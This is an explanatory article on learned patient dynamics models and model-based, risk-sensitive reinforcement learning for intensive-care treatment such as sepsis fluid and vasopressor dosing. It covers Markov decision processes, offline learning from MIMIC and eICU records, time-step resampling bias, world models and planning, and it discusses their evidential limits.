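# Learned patient dynamics models for treatment planning and risk-sensitive control in healthcare

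## Treatment as a sequence of decisions

A learned patient dynamics model is a statistical model, fitted to medical records, that predicts how a patient's condition will change under each available treatment. Model-based reinforcement learning uses these predictions to choose a sequence of treatments, aiming for good outcomes over the whole course of illness and not just at the next step. Risk-sensitive control means choosing treatments based on the full distribution of possible outcomes, with extra weight on the bad ones. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to fluid dosing in sepsis, ventilator settings, chemotherapy and insulin delivery, as Frost, Vaidya and Harris note in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026). The example used here is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs.

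### One patient in intensive care

Suppose a 58-year-old man weighing 70 kg has septic shock, in which sepsis drives blood pressure dangerously low. His mean arterial pressure (roughly, the average over a heartbeat) is 54 mm Hg, and his blood lactate is high, which is often a sign that tissues are short of oxygen. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2026 guidelines suggest at least 30 mL of intravenous fluid per kilogram in the first three hours, or at least 2.1 litres for him, and set an initial pressure target of 65 mm Hg. If fluid alone does not raise his pressure to the target, doctors add a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Norepinephrine is the first choice.

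Six hours later, he has had the fluid and is receiving norepinephrine, but his lactate is still high. More fluid might improve the blood supply to his organs, or it might collect in his lungs. More norepinephrine would raise his blood pressure but can narrow the vessels so much that some tissues get too little blood. The guidelines accept either a liberal or a restrictive fluid strategy, depending on the patient and the hospital, and rate the certainty of the evidence as low. Whatever his doctors choose will change his condition, and they will have to decide again in a few hours.

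### The Markov decision process

In reinforcement learning, the *state* is the summary of the patient's condition and history used to make each decision. In intensive-care studies, it usually contains age and weight, vital signs, laboratory results, ventilator settings, fluid balance and severity scores, according to *Beyond Prediction*, a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare by Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025). The *action* is the treatment over the next interval, such as 500 mL of fluid and no change in norepinephrine.

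The *reward* is a number that scores what follows a decision. Perera and colleagues describe short-term rewards that track severity scores and long-term ones that track survival. Setting this number is more a medical and ethical judgement than a technical one. Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues point out in *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* (2025) that tolerability, cost and quality of life matter as well as survival. They add that a treatment with no immediate benefit may still be the better one in the long run.

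The *return* adds up the rewards over the course of treatment, usually with later ones discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1. With a decision every four hours, an outcome three days away is 18 steps ahead. That outcome keeps about 83% of its weight at γ = 0.99 but only 15% at γ = 0.9, so the lower value favours short-term improvements, such as better blood pressure tonight.

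A *policy* is a rule that maps a state to a treatment, or to probabilities over treatments. The *behaviour policy* consists of the unwritten treatment habits of the clinicians who produced the recorded data. If 30% of recorded patients in our example patient's state got more fluid and 70% got more norepinephrine, those percentages are the behaviour policy for that state, even if no single doctor followed such a rule.

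A *transition probability* is the chance that a patient moves from the present state to a particular next state under a given treatment. When there are few possible states, researchers can estimate it by counting. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) describes this method. Suppose the records show that patients in this state received more norepinephrine on 200 occasions, and that on 130 of them the pressure was above 65 mm Hg four hours later. The estimated probability of that improvement is 130/200, or 0.65.

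Together these parts make a *Markov decision process*, which mathematicians write as the tuple (S, A, P, R, γ): the set of states, the set of actions, the transition probabilities, the reward function and the discount factor. The word "Markov" stands for an assumption. Given the present state and treatment, nothing earlier in the patient's history adds any information about what comes next. Under that assumption the dynamics model takes a simple form:

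p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

This is the probability of the next state, given the current state and treatment. A *world model* is a dynamics model, usually with a learned internal state, that can generate whole simulated trajectories. A *rollout* is a trajectory generated by applying the model step by step.

The Markov assumption is doubtful for real patients, mainly because nobody sees their true state. Clinical observations measure it only partially, as Liu, Li and colleagues stress in *Medical world models* (2026). For example, two patients may have identical charts even though one has an undetected abscess. They will respond differently to the same treatment, but nothing in the data distinguishes them. Staff also take measurements at irregular times, leave many out, and work with an incomplete understanding of the physiology. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis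 using reinforcement learning* calls its own state vector a "pragmatic approximation" of the underlying condition, and lists control of the infection's source, antimicrobial decisions, clinicians' judgement and earlier treatment among the factors it may have missed.

The formal remedy is the *partially observable Markov decision process*. It adds a set of possible observations and a function Z(o | s′, a), the probability of observing o after treatment a has brought the patient to state s′. The decision-maker works from a belief about the hidden state, which recurrent networks, transformers and other architectures can build from the history of observations and treatments. But the history helps only if the hidden factor has left some trace in the chart, and the abscess may not have.

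### Learning without experiments on patients

In a game, a reinforcement learning program improves by trying moves and observing the results. Doing this at the bedside would expose patients to possibly harmful treatments just to train the program, which Frost and colleagues consider unjustifiable outside a formal trial. *Offline reinforcement learning* instead learns a policy from recorded data only. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) gave the standard account of it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) clarifies two related terms that cause confusion. Off-policy learning uses data from some other policy but may also collect more, while "batch" learning sometimes means offline learning and sometimes means collecting new data in rounds.

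*Off-policy evaluation* uses data gathered under one policy to estimate how a new policy would perform, without running a trial. One method gives more weight to recorded patients whose treatment matched what the new policy would have chosen.

Both tasks depend on *support*, the combinations of state and treatment that occur often enough in the data to learn from. If doctors almost never withheld vasopressors at a pressure of 45 mm Hg, the records contain almost no evidence of what withholding them would do. To quantify the problem, Chi and colleagues divide how often the best policy would produce each pair of state and treatment by how often the data contain it, then take the largest ratio. A value near 1 means that the records already resemble expert care. If the best policy uses a treatment that nobody gave, the ratio is infinite. *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical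 Circulatory Support Decisions* concludes that a policy should abstain outside the support of the data, but adds that no one has yet tested this rule in heart-support devices.

There are two broad ways to get from records to a policy. *Model-free* methods learn the value of each action directly. That value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from giving treatment a in state s and following a stated policy from then on. Q-learning, the best-known example, adjusts its estimates of Q from one recorded transition after another and never predicts what the patient will look like next. *Model-based* methods work in two stages. They first estimate the transition probabilities (and the rewards, where these are unknown), and then plan, using the relation

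Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over possible next states s′ and the maximum over the treatments a′ available there. In words, a treatment is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the states it may lead to, assuming the best choices afterwards.

The statistical case for models is fairly strong. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) report in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that model-based algorithms make the best possible use of data both offline and online, even when data are very scarce. Standard versions of Q-learning use data less efficiently in some regimes. It is not yet known whether any model-free method can match the data efficiency of model-based algorithms while still using less memory.

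Chi and colleagues show that a planner can find a near-optimal policy from far fewer records than it would take to estimate every transition probability reliably, provided that it lowers the estimated value of treatments with little data. A model with 500 states and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor has 500 × 500 × 25 = 6.25 million of these probabilities, more than most hospital datasets could be used to estimate reliably. Planning can work with less data because it needs the average value of the states that follow a treatment, which can be accurate even when the individual probabilities are not. The theorem assumes a finite set of fully observed states and independent samples, and hospital records guarantee neither full observation nor independence. It therefore supports the approach in principle but does not establish which method works better on patients.

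Models also have practical advantages. If a hospital decides that kidney injury should weigh more heavily in the reward, its analysts can plan again with the same model, as long as the state includes kidney function. Clinicians can also compare a model's predictions, such as a fall in lactate to 2.5, with the values recorded in the chart, at least for the treatment the patient actually received. They can't check a Q-value this way when it is for a policy that nobody followed.

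However, a patient's transition function is hard to estimate, as Perera and colleagues warn, and in a rollout each step's error carries into the next. A model-free method avoids this source of error and can use well-tested standard algorithms. This may be why most of the 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning that Frost and colleagues reviewed were model-free, while every model-based method among them was custom-built. The data still limit both approaches. A model-free method has to estimate the value of treatments that few patients received, and without new experience nothing will correct an overestimate.

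### The intensive-care databases

Much of this research draws on two public collections of American intensive-care records. The first is MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The current version, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), covers 94,458 intensive-care stays by 65,366 people between 2008 and 2022. It holds charted vital signs, laboratory results, infusions, fluid output, procedures and dates of death up to a year after discharge. Researchers get access after they complete training in human-subjects research and sign a data use agreement.

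The second database, eICU, covers many hospitals in less depth than MIMIC covers one. Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*, report 200,859 unit stays by 139,367 patients at 208 hospitals in 2014 and 2015, all from a remote-monitoring programme run by Philips. The Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC's data does not take part in the programme, so researchers can build a model on one database and test it on the other.

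Hospitals collected all of these data for patient care and billing, so the records have gaps. Only 152 of the 208 eICU hospitals have any entries in the drug infusion table, which records vasopressors. For the other 56, a blank may mean that the patient got no norepinephrine or that nobody passed the record on. An analyst who reads every blank as no treatment will teach the model that these patients recovered without the drug, even if some received it. In MIMIC, the curators shifted each patient's dates to protect privacy, so the true year of admission is known only to within a three-year window. The behaviour policy in the data is therefore a blend of practice from 2008 onwards, all of it older than the 2026 guidelines.

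The choice of outcome also matters. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that in an earlier release of the dataset, 11.6% of intensive-care stays ended with a death in hospital, while one-year mortality was 38.6%. A reward for leaving hospital alive therefore counts many patients who died within the year as successes.

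### Three claims that need separate evidence

Papers on learned treatment policies tend to conflate three claims: that the model forecasts well, that it predicts the effect of a treatment, and that the policy derived from it helps patients.

Forecasting is the easiest to check because researchers can hold back some records and compare the model's predictions with what happened next. For our patient, this means predicting his blood pressure and lactate under the care he received. Even for forecasting, the evidence is thinner than the number of papers suggests. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a systematic review of 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care, extracted a measure of discrimination (how well a model ranks patients by risk) from 64. Only 38 reported calibration (whether a predicted risk of 20% comes true about 20% of the time). The model was tested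 on outside data in 27 studies, and three did so prospectively.

Predicting a treatment's effect means estimating, for example, how a patient's lactate would differ if doctors gave him 500 mL of fluid instead of more norepinephrine. The records show only one of those outcomes. Doctors give more norepinephrine to sicker patients, so a model can forecast deaths accurately by treating a high dose as a sign of severe illness, yet may be badly wrong about what lowering the dose would do. *Beyond Generative AI* (Qazi, Nadeem and Yaqub, 2025) grades medical world models on a four-level scale: forecasting, prediction conditional on an action, comparison of alternative futures to support a decision, and planning. Most systems it reviews reach only the first or second level, and it warns that simulated futures may look realistic and still be wrong about treatment effects.

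Whether the policy helps patients also depends on a reward that captures what they need, a planner that stays where the model is reliable, and clinicians who act on the advice. It does not strictly require accurate effect estimates, because a model that overstates every treatment's benefit by the same amount still ranks the treatments correctly. But nobody can tell from the model alone whether its errors are uniform, and a retrospective estimate of benefit has many of the same weaknesses. The OVISS study, described in *ABC's of AI*, used data from more than 14,000 patients and trained a model on when to start vasopressin, a second vasopressor. It projected an odds ratio for death of 0.81 had the model guided their care, but doctors had already treated these patients without it. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 45 relied on historical data alone, two used a simulator,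 and three evaluated their policy in a prospective human trial.

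## How patient records become a dynamics model

A hospital record is a list of timestamped events, such as a blood pressure at 10:02, a lactate result at 10:40, and a higher norepinephrine rate at 10:55. Most dynamics models need a table with one row for each time step and a value in every column. Researchers make many small decisions when converting the list to a table, and some of these change what the model learns about treatment.

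### Time steps

Sepsis studies usually use four-hour time steps, a convention that goes back to a 2018 system called the AI Clinician. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 sepsis studies. Ten used only four-hour steps, two used one-hour steps and one tried both.

Within each step, the analyst typically averages the measurements and reduces treatment to two numbers, the total volume of fluid and the highest vasopressor dose. Dividing each number into five levels gives 25 possible treatments. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) uses one level for no treatment and four for the quartiles of the doses physicians gave, while Sun and Tang use fixed clinical thresholds. Under either scheme, 500 mL of fluid given in 20 minutes to a patient whose blood pressure has collapsed is the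 same action as 500 mL given over four hours, and ten minutes at a high dose of norepinephrine is the same action as four hours at that dose.

### Missing values

Nurses may chart a heart rate every hour while the laboratory measures lactate only a few times a day, so many rows of the table have no lactate value. Those gaps can be filled by carrying the last value forward, which assumes that lactate has not changed since. Drawing a straight line between two measurements looks more natural, but it uses the later measurement to fill in the hours before it was taken, giving the model information that a bedside system would not yet have.

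Lu and Nemati (2026), in *Learning Response-Aware Patient Dynamics for Respiratory Support*, fill each gap in a patient's record with the median of the training patients. If a patient's lactate was 4.8 three hours ago and has not been measured since, a median of 1.7 makes him look as if he has recovered. To guard against this, Lu and Nemati add two columns for each variable, one showing whether the value is real or filled in and the other showing how long ago staff last measured it. They also score the model's predictions only against real measurements. With 50 variables and a six-hour forecast, their development data would contain about 2.4 million values to score against if staff had measured every variable every hour, but only 1.05 million (44%) were measured.

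The extra columns that record whether a test was done are also informative. Doctors tend to order a lactate test when they are worried about a patient, so a model can treat the order itself as a warning sign, as long as ordering habits stay the same.

### When the effect comes before the cause

A less obvious problem arises when a measurement and the treatment it prompted fall within the same step. Suppose a step runs from 08:00 to 12:00. Our patient's pressure drops to 52 mm Hg at 10:00, a nurse raises the norepinephrine dose at 10:10, and by 11:30 the pressure is 68.

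If the analyst pairs the treatment with measurements from the same four hours, the state that supposedly led to the decision already includes the recovery that followed it, a problem called look-ahead bias. The recommended fix is to pair the treatment with measurements from the previous step, 04:00 to 08:00. But then the drop in pressure at 10:00 becomes part of the *next* state, and the table shows a stable patient whose pressure fell after receiving more norepinephrine.

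Frost and colleagues measured how often dividing a patient's record into time steps reverses the apparent order of events, using 12,238 patients in MIMIC-IV who received continuous insulin. They found 39,342 cases in which a high glucose reading preceded an increase in insulin, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 in which a low reading preceded a reduction, with a median delay of 8 minutes. Dividing the record into steps reversed the apparent order in more than 70% of these pairs. Shorter steps do not solve the problem, because two events 14 minutes apart, placed at random, fall in the same one-hour step about 77% of the time, compared with about 94% for a four-hour step. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose, because a high and a low reading in the same step can average to a normal one.

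To test whether this harms the resulting policies, Frost and colleagues simulated 30 people with type 1 diabetes using the UVA/Padova simulator, which American regulators accept in place of animal studies of insulin controllers. A reinforcement learning program stood in for a competent but imperfect clinician and adjusted insulin at random intervals of between 10 minutes and two hours. The researchers then trained three algorithms on the resulting data, one that imitates the clinician and two standard model-free methods. Each learned from the original record, from a version that treated every 10 minutes as a separate decision, and from versions averaged over two and four hours.

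With the original timings, the two model-free methods clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. When trained on data averaged over four-hour intervals, all three algorithms did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than when trained on the original data. A retrospective evaluation on the averaged data did not reveal this and predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved.

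The experiment used random intervals between decisions, whereas real clinicians act sooner when a patient deteriorates. It also tested no model-based methods. A dynamics model fitted to the same averaged table would probably have the same problem, because its training data would contain the same reversed pairs, but nobody has measured the size of the effect for such models. Resampling is widespread in healthcare studies, and Frost and colleagues found it in 43 of the 50 they reviewed.

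Evidence from real sepsis records is weaker. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database. For each step length, they trained a network to predict the next step's measurements, learned a policy that avoids treatments clinicians rarely chose, and estimated the policy's value from held-out patients. Survival scored 100 points and death 0, so the values are estimated survival percentages. The clinicians' value was 94.1. The table shows the results for one set of policies on test data divided into one-hour steps. The effective sample size is roughly the number of patients, out of about 2,750 in the test set, on which each estimate is based.

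| Step used to learn the policy | Forecast error (mean squared) | Estimated value (95% interval) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.229 | 95.8 (93.5–97.9) | 48 |
| 2 hours | 0.268 | 96.3 (94.1–98.0) | 47 |
| 4 hours | 0.401 | 97.6 (94.0–99.4) | 26 |
| 8 hours | 0.436 | 93.3 (91.6–96.4) | 50 |

The forecast error rises with the step length, as expected, because predicting eight hours ahead is harder than predicting one. Sun and Tang judge the one-hour and two-hour policies the best overall, discounting the four-hour result because it rests on so few patients, but all the intervals overlap. When they tested the same policies on four-hour data, the estimates lay within 0.6 points of one another, and when they used a neural network to imitate the clinicians during training, the advantage of short steps disappeared. I don't think these figures prove that four hours is too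 long, and they do not show that it is safe either.

The alternative is to give up fixed steps. A *semi-Markov* model predicts the time until the next decision along with the next state:

p(sₖ₊₁, Δtₖ | sₖ, aₖ)

Here k counts decisions instead of hours, and Δtₖ is the time from decision k to the next one. The discount factor becomes γ raised to the power Δtₖ, so a reward six hours away is discounted by the same amount however many decisions are made before it arrives. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* showed how to adapt nearly any value-based offline method in this way. Few researchers have done so, and only one of the 50 studies in Frost and colleagues' review modelled irregular decision times explicitly.

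### Counting, smoothing and hidden patient parameters

Once the table exists, the simplest dynamics model comes from counting transitions, as in the earlier norepinephrine example:

P(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

Here N is the number of times each combination occurs in the records. Since no two patients have identical charts, the analyst has to group similar patients before counting. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes how the AI Clinician used a clustering algorithm to group patients on 48 variables. Each cluster became a state, and the counts came from 80% of MIMIC-III. The method assumes that everyone in a cluster has the same prospects under the same treatment. If a cluster mixes patients with and without heart failure, the model assigns all of them the average response to fluid, which may be wrong for both groups.

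*Gaussian processes* do away with clusters. They treat the change in a patient's condition as an unknown smooth function of the state and treatment:

xₜ₊₁ − xₜ = f(xₜ, aₜ) + ε, with f ~ GP(0, k)

The kernel k is a formula for how similar two situations are, and ε is random noise with variance σ². For a new situation, the predicted change is a weighted combination of the recorded changes y:

mean = k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

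variance = k** − k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k*

The vector k* holds the similarity of the new situation to each recorded one, K holds the similarities among the recorded ones, and k** is the new situation's similarity to itself. Where the records contain nothing similar, k* is close to zero and the variance stays near its maximum. The method's main advantage is that this variance shows where the records are too sparse to support a prediction. Its main drawback is that exact computation grows with the cube of the number of records, so doubling the data requires eight times as much computation. The method also assumes that similar patients on similar doses respond similarly, which fails when a small difference moves a patient past a threshold.

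Neither approach allows for lasting differences between patients who look alike. The *hidden-parameter Markov decision process*, which Finale Doshi-Velez and George Konidaris proposed in 2013, adds a short list of unobserved numbers wᵢ for each patient i:

p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, wᵢ), with wᵢ ~ N(0, Σ)

All patients share the same transition function, and wᵢ adjusts it to the individual. In our example, wᵢ might capture how strongly this man's blood pressure responds to norepinephrine. The model starts with an estimate of wᵢ based on the whole population and revises it after each dose. In 2017 Taylor Killian and colleagues used a Bayesian neural network for the shared function, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of single values. They tested it on tasks that included simulated HIV treatment. The approach assumes that wᵢ stays fixed, which is doubtful in sepsis because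 a patient's response to vasopressors can change as the illness progresses.

### Equations in continuous time

A *neural differential equation* describes the rate of change at each moment and so needs no time steps:

dz/dt = f(z(t), a(t))

Here z is the patient's internal state, a(t) is the treatment at time t, and f is a neural network. A numerical solver adds up the changes between any two times, so the model can use measurements from 10:02 and 10:40 at their recorded times. The equation assumes smooth change between measurements, so modeling a sudden bleed or a rapid injection requires an extra rule that lets the state jump.

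For some conditions, physiologists already know a good part of f. A standard simplified model of glucose control has two equations:

dG/dt = −(p₁ + X)G + p₁G_b + D

dX/dt = −p₂X + p₃(I − I_b)

G is blood glucose, I is insulin in the blood, and G_b and I_b are their resting levels. X is the delayed effect of insulin, and D is glucose arriving from food. The constants p₁, p₂ and p₃ differ between people. As long as p₃ is positive, extra insulin can only lower predicted glucose. A purely learned model lacks this constraint, and one fitted to the reversed pairs described above could easily learn that extra insulin raises glucose.

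A *hybrid* model adds a learned correction to the known equations:

dx/dt = f_known(x, a; φᵢ) + g(x, a)

The parameters φᵢ describe the individual patient, and the network g accounts for what the equations leave out. If g is large enough, it can override the physiological equations, so researchers usually limit its size or form. The UVA/Padova simulator also uses physiological equations but has no learned component. Its virtual patients differ in traits such as insulin sensitivity and how quickly their stomachs empty. Sepsis has no equally well-tested set of equations, which is one reason sepsis models rely so heavily on data.

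### Networks with memory

A *recurrent* network reads the record one step at a time and keeps a running summary:

sₖ = f(sₖ₋₁, oₖ, aₖ₋₁), followed by p(oₖ₊₁ | sₖ, aₖ)

The observations at step k are oₖ, and the summary sₖ serves as the state. Sun and Tang trained a network to compress 38 measurements per step, plus all earlier treatments, into 128 numbers, from which it reconstructs the current measurements and predicts the next ones. Some models, such as medDreamer, also make the summary random, so that repeated rollouts from the same patient can differ. All these models assume that a fixed-length summary retains everything relevant from the past. In practice, it retains whatever helped with the training task, which may not include a rare allergy or an operation three days ago.

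Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, can instead refer back to earlier events directly. Kan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PatientWM*, use a causally masked sequence model, meaning one that has access only to the past, on six-hour steps from the MIMIC databases:

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + Δ(zₜ, αₜ, Hₜ)

The current state zₜ combines the available laboratory values, clinical facts and waveforms, αₜ encodes the treatment, and Hₜ is an ordered list of recent states and treatments. Two patients with the same blood pressure can therefore have different forecasts if one has been improving on a falling dose and the other has been getting worse on a rising one. The assumption is that anything older than the list matters only through the current state.

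Removing this history lowered performance more than removing the treatments. On seven outcomes in MIMIC-III, the full PatientWM model had an AUROC of 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking of patients by risk. Without treatments it fell to 0.61, and without history to 0.55. The best competing model, SepsisAgent, reached 0.62. On a different set of events in MIMIC-IV, however, PatientWM and SepsisAgent scored almost the same (0.799 and 0.797), so PatientWM's advantage depends a good deal on the task. PatientWM also predicts a single next state rather than a distribution over possible ones, which limits its use for estimating how severe bad outcomes could be. Kan and colleagues state that they aim to model the pattern in the observed data, not the law by which patients respond to treatment.

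### A language model as a simulated patient

Mu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EHRWorld*, dispense with the table altogether. They convert 110,513 hospital episodes from MIMIC-IV into sequences of about 17.5 million timestamped events and fine-tune language models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on them. At each point the model receives the patient's history and a set of orders, and predicts the result of each test:

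P(Vₜ | Sₜ, Aₜ) = ∏ⱼ P(vₜ⁽ʲ⁾ | Sₜ, Aₜ)

Sₜ contains the time, demographic details, diagnoses and all earlier events. Aₜ is the set of orders, and vₜ⁽ʲ⁾ is the result of order j. Drugs and procedures produce no immediate result, but they join the history and so affect later predictions. The model predicts a lactate only when someone orders one, so there are no missing values to fill in. Anyone using the model for planning therefore has to supply the future test orders as well as the treatments. The product in the formula also assumes that results at the same moment are independent given the history and orders. Lactate and blood pH from a single sample are still dependent, so the model may generate a pair of values that rarely occurs in a real patient.

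Mu and colleagues tested the model in two ways on 579 held-out episodes. In next-step prediction, the model always has the true history. In full-trajectory prediction, it works from its own earlier predictions, so errors can build up from admission to discharge. The share of numerical results predicted within 25% of the true value was 81% for next-step prediction and 72% for full-trajectory prediction with the 14-billion-parameter model. With GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model that OpenAI has since superseded, the share fell from 79% to 67%. The gap between the two models was 2 percentage points for one step and 5 over a whole stay, which supports judging dynamics models by their full-trajectory predictions.

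These results probably overstate EHRWorld's accuracy, because the diagnoses in Sₜ come from the discharge summary, which doctors write at the end of the stay, yet the model has them from the first day. A final diagnosis of *E. coli* bloodstream infection, for example, makes the result of the blood culture almost certain. GPT-5.2 had the same episode-level context in this comparison, but it wasn't trained on these records, so it had less chance to learn how the hospital's diagnoses relate to its results. That may explain part of the gap on categorical results such as cultures, where EHRWorld scored 0.91 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mu and colleagues also dropped episodes above the 90th percentile for length of stay or for the number of tests or drugs, which presumably removed many of the sickest patients. They did not test whether the simulator helps anyone choose a treatment.

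### A worked case: breathing support

The model by Lu and Nemati shows what happens when researchers try to separate the course of an illness from the contribution of treatment. It covers patients who breathe room air, ordinary oxygen, high-flow oxygen through the nose, or air under pressure from a mask. It takes six hours of hourly data and forecasts the next six. A recurrent model would normally predict the next measurements in one go. Lu and Nemati split the predicted change into two parts:

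Δxₜ = F_base(sₜ) + gₜ ⊙ F_treat(sₜ, aₜ)

F_base is the change expected from the patient's state alone, and F_treat is the additional change associated with the breathing support. The gate gₜ contains a number between 0 and 1 for each measurement, and ⊙ multiplies each number by the matching entry in F_treat, so support can affect oxygen saturation strongly and heart rate hardly at all. The model adds the predicted change to the current measurements, updates its internal state, and repeats this for the next hour.

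On its own, this split means nothing. Suppose the model predicts that a patient's breathing rate will fall by 3 breaths a minute on high-flow oxygen. It could assign a fall of 1 to the baseline and 2 to the oxygen, or a fall of 5 to the baseline and a rise of 2 to the oxygen. Both add up to the same forecast, so the data cannot choose between them. Lu and Nemati settle the matter by using room air as the reference. If the treatment part must be zero on room air, only one split remains:

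F_base(s) = F(s, room air)

treatment part = F(s, a) − F(s, room air)

Here F(s, a) is the average change in the data for patients in state s on support a. Training penalizes a non-zero treatment part on room air, so that part is approximately zero there.

The mathematics is sound, but it relies on comparisons that the records may not contain. About a quarter of the forecasts in the development data started with a patient on room air, who could presumably manage without support. Hardly any of these patients resembled someone struggling on high-flow oxygen, so the baseline for that person is an extrapolation. Even where similar patients appear in both groups, they may differ in ways the chart does not show. Lu and Nemati state that the treatment part is not a causal effect.

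Lu and Nemati trained the model on 6,762 patients and tested it on later patients from the same institution and on 791 patients from another. The simplest baseline was a forecast of no change. At the second institution, the model's typical error was 0.880 standard deviations, against 0.901 for the no-change forecast, an improvement of about 2%. An ordinary recurrent network also scored 0.880. Lu and Nemati put more weight on measurements that changed by more than a quarter of a standard deviation. On these, the model improved on the no-change forecast by 9.7% for later patients and 4.2% at the second institution, compared with 8.7% and 4.2% for the recurrent network. The paper's counts of these larger changes are inconsistent (one table gives 7,316 in total for the validation group, another gives 8,275 for oxygen saturation alone), so small differences on this subset deserve some caution.

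The data exclude patients who went onto a ventilator within 12 hours of arriving in intensive care, because each record stops when doctors put the patient on a ventilator and the researchers needed 12 hours of data. These are the patients for whom the choice of support was most urgent.

### How many medical world models exist

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models in healthcare*, searched four databases in July 2026 and screened 1,455 unique records. Fourteen studies met their strict definition. To qualify, a study had to test a learned model of how a patient's or an environment's state changes and show at least one working capability, such as learned transitions, simulation under different treatments or multi-step rollouts. The definition excluded both models that predict only a single endpoint and conventional health-economic models with transition probabilities set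 in advance.

The count of fourteen probably leaves out some of the work described here. The search covered work from 2018 onward and relied on phrases such as "world model" and "state transition model", so it could miss a Gaussian process for drug dosing under another name. Fan and colleagues partly automated the screening and do not present the result as a systematic review. But the definition is loose enough that a model could meet it without taking treatment as an input. Most of the studies they discuss are retrospective, limited to one task or preclinical.

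## Planning treatment with a learned model

A dynamics model predicts what would follow each treatment, and planning uses those predictions to search for the treatments with the best expected return. If the model has a few hundred states, a computer can find its best policy exactly. Larger models need approximations, which differ in how they let prediction errors build up.

### Working backwards through a small model

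The exact planning method is *dynamic programming*. In an invented example, a patient is either in shock or recovering, and doctors choose a treatment every four hours. In shock, fluid gives a 40% chance of recovering by the next decision, a 50% chance of staying in shock and a 10% chance of death. Norepinephrine gives a 60% chance of recovering, a 20% chance of staying in shock and a 20% chance of death. A recovering patient has an 80% chance of leaving intensive care alive and a 20% chance of going back into shock. Leaving alive earns a reward of 1 and death earns 0, with no discounting, so the value of a state is the chance of leaving alive.

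The planner first sets the value of both states to 0, then applies the earlier equation for Q(s, a) to every state repeatedly until the values stop changing. After one pass, recovering is worth 0.80 and shock is still worth 0. On the second pass, norepinephrine in shock is worth 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.48 and fluid 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.32. Each further pass extends the planning horizon by four hours. Norepinephrine has the higher value through the fourth pass (0.653 against 0.646), but fluid overtakes it on the fifth (0.692 against 0.680) because fluid leaves more patients alive, and those still in shock can be treated again. In the long run, always choosing fluid in shock gives a 76% chance of leaving alive, against 71% for norepinephrine.

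The AI Clinician used a variant of this method, with similar patients grouped into 750 states. With 25 treatments, each pass takes about 14 million multiplications, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. Dividing each of 42 measurements into five levels instead would produce about 2 × 10²⁹ states, too many for any computer to work through.

### Model predictive control

*Model predictive control* plans only for the patient at hand. Starting from the patient's current state, the planner predicts the results of many treatment sequences over the next few steps and picks the best one. Staff give only the first treatment in that sequence, and four hours later the planner starts again from new measurements. With 25 possible treatments at each of five steps, there are about 9.8 million sequences, so most planners sample some of them and refine the promising ones.

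Replanning replaces predicted values with measured ones. If the model predicted a lactate of 2.5 and the laboratory reports 4.1, the next plan starts from 4.1. However, new measurements do not correct a wrong estimate of a treatment's effect, so the planner can make the same mistake every four hours.

The choice of treatment can also depend on how many steps ahead the planner looks. In the invented model above, a planner that looks four steps ahead would choose norepinephrine, and one that looks five steps ahead would choose fluid. The usual remedy is to add an estimate of the value of the final predicted state, but then the plan depends on the accuracy of that estimate. This is less of a problem for insulin controllers, the main clinical use of this method, because glucose responds within hours.

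Medical world models often plan in a simpler way, by comparing a handful of candidate treatments. Liu and colleagues describe MeWM, a world model for cancer that generates the candidates, simulates the tumour after each one and compares the outcomes.

### How errors accumulate

Every method that looks several steps ahead feeds the model's predictions back into the model. The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits the damage this can do. It puts a ceiling on the gap between a policy's value in the model and its value in reality, based on the size of the model's one-step errors. For rewards between 0 and 1, the standard form is:

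|V − V̂| ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)²

V is the policy's true expected return, and V̂ is the return the model predicts. ε is the largest error in the predicted reward, and δ is the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. If 70% of patients in some state improve and the model predicts 72%, that share is 0.02 for that state. With discount factor γ, 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the effect of transition errors on the predicted return grows with the square of this horizon, while the effect of reward errors grows only in proportion to it.

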